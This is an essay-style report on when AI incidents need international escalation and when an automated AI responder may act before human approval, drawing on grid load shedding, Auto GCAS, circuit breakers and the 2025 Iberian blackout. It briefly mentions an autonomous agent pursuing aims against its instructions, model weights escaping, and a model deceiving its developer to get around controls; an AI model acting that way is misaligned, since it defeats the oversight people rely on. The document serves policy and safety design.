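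The historical cases that Wilkinson and colleagues examine show that crises can lead to new institutions, but the results depend on earlier preparation. Governments may write poor rules when they are frightened, and special powers can outlast the emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues want crisis powers to remain subject to democratic accountability. For an AI institute with the right to shut down models, this should at least mean that someone outside the institute decides when the crisis is over.

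### When to raise the alarm

A coordinated response can't begin until somebody decides that an incident is serious enough to need one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention. Assessors ask whether AI helped to cause the incident, whether existing rules exclude it, and whether it belongs to a small group of emergencies that always qualify. Those emergencies are AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and a developer's loss of control.

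The remaining criteria concern links to similar incidents, the type and severity of harm, cross-border spread, permanent damage that affects other countries, and near misses. An incident can lead to full escalation, a lower-level alert or no international action. The researchers applied the criteria to ten cases, some with invented variations. Five led to escalation and two to alerts, including one in which an autonomous agent pursued aims that conflicted with its instructions. The other three, among them an alleged ricin plot and a case of military targeting, led to no action.

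The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events. The same team designed the criteria and judged the cases, so other assessors might reach different results. Because the criteria concern international action, a disaster within one country could fall below the threshold even if many people die. National governments would need their own criteria.

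Gomez and colleagues point out that, under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, developers mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. SB 53 has one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The harm requirement is a serious limitation in fast-moving emergencies, because a developer may know that its model has escaped long before it learns whether anyone has been hurt.

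Thresholds can also be too high. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. If a faulty responder kept 200,000 patients' records offline for 30 hours and nobody could prove that it had caused a death, the incident would probably not qualify. The EU's rules for computer failures in finance set lower thresholds, and the hospital incident would exceed two of them, 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption.

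A six-hour blackout is serious but arguably reversible, because the power comes back on. A developer might therefore conclude that the two-day deadline for reporting "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure does not apply, even though the failure could happen again the next night. Any deaths would still have to be reported under other provisions, but it may take weeks to establish that the blackout caused them.

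Rules that apply to each incident separately will also miss some correlated failures. If the same model makes a small mistake at 40 hospitals and each mistake delays five patients, no hospital has a major incident, even though 200 patients are delayed in total. The financial rules require companies to group failures that have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would have to require hospitals to report small failures in a common format, because no hospital could detect the pattern alone.

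Lower thresholds would produce more false alarms, and officials who receive thousands of minor reports may start to ignore them. For harm that continues at a low level, Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance and reacting when the rate changes abnormally. If a responder normally isolates about 100 healthy computers a day by mistake, a day with 400 would lead to a report. The same method could detect a growing dependence on AI, which involves no single incident. For example, a power company that needs eight engineers to restart the grid by hand could have to notify its regulator when it has only ten left.

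## When is it reasonable to let a machine act first?

Letting a machine act before a person approves is reasonable if waiting would probably do more harm than a false alarm, and if people have already limited what the machine can do and for how long. Power grids, fighter jets and stock exchanges have used this kind of automatic protection for years. But the protection follows narrow rules, and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 showed how badly such rules can work in an emergency their designers did not expect.

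### Machines that already act without asking

When a power grid has too little electricity, relays disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their supply, which is called load shedding. In Britain in August 2019, load shedding cut off over a million customers for nearly an hour, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre. The rest of the country kept its power.

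Some American fighter jets have a system called Auto GCAS that prevents them from flying into the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, explains that the system compares the jet's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in an F-16 and was less than four seconds from crashing when the system pulled the jet up. His instructor learned what had happened only later, from a recording of the cockpit display.

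The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory has an interest in the system's success and gives no figure for unnecessary pull-ups. But the system acts only at the last instant, after a conscious pilot has had every chance to turn away, which makes false alarms rarer and leaves the decision with the pilot for as long as possible.

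Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a steep fall. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020.

| | Load shedding | Auto GCAS | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Grid frequency falls to a set level | A crash is imminent | The index falls 7% |
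| Permitted action | Disconnect a set share of demand | Level the wings and pull up | Pause trading |
| Duration | Until operators reconnect customers | Seconds | 15 minutes |
| Way back | Operators restore supply in stages | The pilot takes over again | Exchanges reopen trading |
| Record | Relay and grid measurements | Cockpit recording | Log of orders and trades |

Each of these systems can take only one kind of action, which people chose in advance. The region's AI responder could isolate servers, transfer electricity and divert ambulances in combinations that nobody has reviewed, so the good record of a pull-up manoeuvre is only weak evidence that the responder would be safe.

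### Load shedding step by step

European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, more power stations disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid can collapse within seconds.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* sets the thresholds. In continental Europe, when the frequency falls to 49 Hz, relays must start by disconnecting customers who account for 5% of national demand. They must have disconnected 45% by the time it reaches 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. With six evenly spaced steps, the total disconnected would be 5% at 49 Hz, 13% at 48.8 Hz, 21% at 48.6 Hz, and so on.

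Suppose a country is using 30,000 megawatts and loses 3,000 megawatts of generation that its reserves can't replace. At 49 Hz, the relays disconnect 1,500 megawatts of demand. Half the shortage remains, so the frequency keeps falling, but more slowly. At 48.8 Hz, the relays disconnect another 2,400 megawatts. Supply now exceeds demand by 900 megawatts, so the frequency rises and the remaining steps aren't needed. The relays have disconnected about 13% of demand, but without load shedding the whole country might have lost power.

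Grid companies make the difficult choices, such as whether a hospital matters more than a factory, long before an emergency. During the emergency, a relay only measures the grid's frequency and opens a switch. The European Commission's rules require the companies to list high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them, and to use only necessary measures. Storage plants that are drawing electricity must switch to generating it or disconnect before ordinary customers lose power. Companies must also avoid adding any deliberate delay to the relays.

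### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but both countries still lost power because voltage was too high, and load shedding is a remedy for low frequency. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some of them for up to 16 hours.

Lightly loaded power lines raise voltage. Power stations can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, a form of power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they generated less. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less than they should have.

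Shortly after noon, voltage and power flows began to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations with agreed measures, such as reducing exports to France, but these measures also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, sets out what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
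| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |

The grid collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the disconnection near Granada. Each lost plant had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused other plants to disconnect. At some plants, automatic devices that protect against high voltage triggered the disconnection and so contributed to the collapse. Many of the settings on these devices differed from the official requirements.

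According to the grid operator's own account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), about 2,000 megawatts of storage pumps disconnected at 49.5 Hz and another 588 at 49.3 Hz. From 49 Hz, large industrial customers using 1,402 megawatts lost power, and local networks disconnected smaller ones. This load shedding reduced the shortage of electricity but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

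Red Eléctrica blames the power companies for much of the failure, so it is an interested party. In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two of those companies paid for, the American research institute EPRI criticises how the grid was run. But EPRI also warns, as Red Eléctrica does, that load shedding tends to worsen high voltage. The effect is more credible because opposing sides agree on it, although neither has shown that the grid would have survived without load shedding.

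The blackout is also evidence for more automation. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. EPRI contrasts this with a 2022 fault in Sweden, when 35 similar devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. The expert panel now recommends automatic switching.

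An AI controller might have detected that high voltage made load shedding dangerous, which a simple frequency relay cannot do. But Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so the controller's developers would have had to think of the danger themselves and include it in the training.

Red Eléctrica says in a press note, *The SO presents its report* (2025), that it lacks the information to assess load shedding on local networks. An AI responder acting across several organisations would make many more decisions, so investigators would have more to reconstruct.

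### A threshold for acting first

A simple rule can show when acting first is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true. Let L be the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and F the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting first has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so it pays if

pL > (1 − p)F

which is the same as

p > F / (L + F)

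If L is 10 and F is 1, the machine should act when the alarm has more than about a 9% chance of being true. If F is 1,000, the threshold is about 99%. With invented values, the region's choices might look like this:

| Measure | L | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Isolate a record server after nurses have printed medication lists | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Isolate the same server without the lists | 10 | 40 | 80% |
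| Cut power to a district where people use ventilators at home | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

Printing the lists reduces the harm of a mistake, which helps as much as a large improvement in malware detection would. Keeping staff at the night desk also helps, because waiting does little harm if a technician can decide within a few minutes. Reducing L from 10 to 2 raises the threshold for an office computer from 9% to 33%, so the machine should act first less often.

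The rule also takes for granted that the measure works. Suppose it works with probability q when the alarm is true, and otherwise does the same harm as a false alarm. The condition becomes

p × q > F / (L + F)

On 28 April, the relays correctly detected low frequency, so p was close to 1, but load shedding had little chance of saving the grid. Similarly, even when a responder is certain that malware is spreading, disconnecting a server can be the wrong response if the malware has already reached the backups.

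### When the same system judges and acts

The simple rule depends on two further assumptions. One is that waiting lets people find out what is actually happening. A technician who examines a server may discover that a bad update caused the problem. But a duty manager who can see only the responder's dashboard learns nothing new by waiting, so her review delays the response and adds little protection.

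The other assumption is that p is well calibrated, which means that about 10% of the alarms rated at 10% turn out to be true. If the responder both estimates p and acts on it, a small overestimate also lets it act in more cases. Suppose the true probability is 5% but the responder estimates 10%. With L at 10 and F at 1, it will isolate the machine, at an average net loss of 0.45 units per alarm, or 225 units a year if there are 500 such alarms.

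Acting can also hide errors in the responder's estimates. If the responder isolates a computer and no malware spreads, the isolation may have worked, or there may have been no malware. To check the estimates, the hospital could have technicians examine a random sample of isolated computers, using equipment the responder does not control, and compare the results with what the responder estimated.

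Measuring how often a system's alarms are false is practical for frequent alarms, but not for rare ones with very high thresholds. To be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its most serious alarms are false, the system's owners would need to see roughly 300 of them in a row without a false one. At one a month, that would take 25 years. A power company therefore has little basis for trusting an automated responder's 99% certainty rating for a decision to black out a district.

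People also often misjudge how certain they should be, and a manager's claim to be 99% certain would be hard to verify too. But she can telephone the ward, ask a colleague who distrusts the alarm, and explain her decision afterwards. If neither the machine nor the manager can be certain enough, it is better to find a less harmful measure, such as delivering batteries to people on ventilators before cutting their power.

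### Handing over authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as assigning a task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, limits and intentions, and some way for the parties to establish trust. The paper warns that a fully autonomous agent would have to be trusted with moral decisions, which current agents are badly equipped to make.

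Authority is easy to transfer to an AI system, because an engineer can grant it access to a switch, but accountability has to stay with people and organisations. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) helps explain why by distinguishing activating a machine from delegating a function, which usually involves some acceptance by the recipient. Installing a frequency relay is close to activation. An AI responder that chooses which district loses power has received a function, but it can't accept responsibility as an employee can. The power company should therefore name someone who accepts that responsibility and has the right to refuse it if the limits on the system's actions are too loose.

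### Conditions for letting the responder act first

The threshold rule suggests six conditions for delegation, because each makes one of its quantities more favourable or easier to know.

**Action limits fixed beforehand** cap F. Without a cap, nobody can calculate the threshold. The region might let the responder isolate any number of office computers, but only one record server at a time and never the last one that holds a patient's medication list. It also needs a limit for the whole system, since ten harmless transfers of electricity could together overload a line. The Spanish measures against oscillations are a reason to review such limits regularly. The measures, which people had agreed on in advance, worked against the oscillations but raised the voltage on a grid that was vulnerable to high voltage.

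**Having a separate body declare and end the emergency** protects the estimate of p. In the region, this could be a duty officer at the public emergency authority who can reach both hospitals, the power company and the cloud provider. She also needs information from outside the computer network. In July 2021, Iberia was cut off from the rest of the European grid and some customers lost power. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reports that the cause was poor communication between the emergency services and the grid operator. Because the officer may need several minutes to decide, the responder could isolate office computers before she declares an emergency, but would have to wait for her declaration before touching record servers or electricity.

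**Automatic expiry** limits how long a mistake lasts. If isolating a server by mistake does 1 unit of harm an hour, a one-hour limit keeps F at 1 and the threshold at 9%. If the isolation could last 40 hours, the threshold would be 80%. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital permits that tie an agent to a named human owner and lapse at a set time. In its example, an agent may trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. A permit for the responder could work the same way, as long as the responder cannot renew it.

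However, the end of a permit should not automatically reverse everything done under it. Reconnecting every server after an hour could restart the infection. Instead, the responder could lose the right to take new measures, and a named technician could decide which existing ones to keep. At least two people should be able to renew the permit, in case one is unreachable.

**Trying reversible measures first** also reduces F. The responder could block a record server from sending data to other machines while nurses still read from it, and isolate it completely only if the malware keeps spreading. European load shedding follows a similar order, disconnecting storage pumps before customers. But starting with reversible measures can be wrong when only a drastic one works. In 2003, poisonous gas from a well at Kaixian in China killed more than 190 people, according to Liu and colleagues. Chinese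 investigators concluded that the crew had made the disaster worse by failing to set fire to the gas in time. Igniting the gas was irreversible but was the right measure, so the plan for such a site should specify who may order it and when.

**A stop that does not depend on the system** limits F when everything else has gone wrong. A pilot can override Auto GCAS from the cockpit. In the region, hospital technicians need a way to disconnect the responder from their servers by hand, and the power company needs switches that its engineers can operate locally. Both groups also need to be able to reach each other. After the Iberian collapse, voice communication failed at local network companies and generators, which slowed the recovery. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel wants grid operators and key generators to have at least 24 hours of communication that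 does not rely on public networks.

**Staff who practise taking over** reduce L, because waiting for them does less harm. In Spain, several attempts to restart parts of the grid from local power stations failed, and neighbouring areas had to supply those parts instead. The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years. Staff should practise using their authority as well as their equipment. EPRI could not tell from recordings whether Spanish operators thought they were entitled to start generators outside the usual market order. The region's technicians should know that they may overrule the responder even if doing so costs the power company money.

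The invented region does not meet these conditions. Its responder can redirect ambulances to South, which never agreed to the arrangement, and the two-minute veto on isolating record servers depends on a supervisor who may be on another call. The region could reasonably let the responder isolate office computers on its own now, add the record servers once nurses have up-to-date printed lists and technicians have tested the manual disconnection, and leave decisions about ambulances and power cuts to people. Similar gaps are common in research on automated emergency response, where Liu and colleagues found too little testing under stress and inadequate design for safe failure.

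### Stopping and commanding

Letting a machine stop a process is usually safer than letting it issue commands. A stop has one outcome, which engineers can test in advance, while a system that issues commands can choose among many outcomes and combine them. A stop also tends to preserve options. A circuit breaker that pauses trading by mistake delays investors by 15 minutes, but a program that sold shares to calm the market could lose their money.

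This advantage disappears when other people or machines depend on whatever stops. The Iberian cascade consisted largely of automatic stops. Disconnecting can be the safe choice for a single solar plant, because high voltage may damage its equipment, but it was disastrous for the grid when many plants did it within seconds of each other. Hundreds of hospital computers in the region could cause a similar failure if each shut down after detecting something suspicious. Before delegating a stop, the hospital should ask what would happen if every machine stopped at once, and whether the remaining equipment could carry the load.

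People may also react to a stop before it happens. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in, although worries about the economy and the currency also played a part. Regulators suspended the mechanism after four trading days. The American version has a wider gap between its thresholds, which leaves more room for prices to settle after a pause.

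### Attackers and rivals who will not wait

One objection to all these conditions is that attackers will not wait for a duty officer. Their speed is a strong argument for quick, limited measures but a much weaker one for drastic measures. The threshold rule takes speed into account, because a faster attack raises L. If L rises from 10 to 100, the threshold for isolating an office computer falls from 9% to 1%, but the threshold for cutting power to the district falls only from 99% to about 91%.

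An attacker can also exploit a defender's haste by setting off fake alarms. Suppose the hospital gets ten alarms a month with the same warning signs, and two are real, so p is 20%. If an attacker learns what triggers the responder and adds 30 fake alarms, only two in 40 are real, and p falls to 5%. A responder that still uses the old estimate will isolate healthy computers, as the attacker intended. Strict action limits protect the hospital even if the responder never detects the fake alarms.

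Preparation can make waiting less harmful without giving the machine more authority. If the hospital divides its network into sections, malware in one section spreads more slowly to the others. Managers can also approve a detailed plan before an attack, so that the responder carries out the agreed measures within seconds and needs help only when the situation falls outside the plan.

Competitive pressure to automate decisions is a harder problem, though common rules can remove much of it where a regulator has authority over all the competitors. Every grid company would rather its neighbours' customers lose power than its own, but European rules require all of them to take part in load shedding. American exchanges likewise pause together, so traders cannot move to one that stays open. Rival governments have no such regulator. Even so, an enemy's automated cyber defences are mainly a reason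 for a country to automate the protection of its own networks. If the country also lets its systems retaliate, a false alarm could start a conflict that no one can undo.
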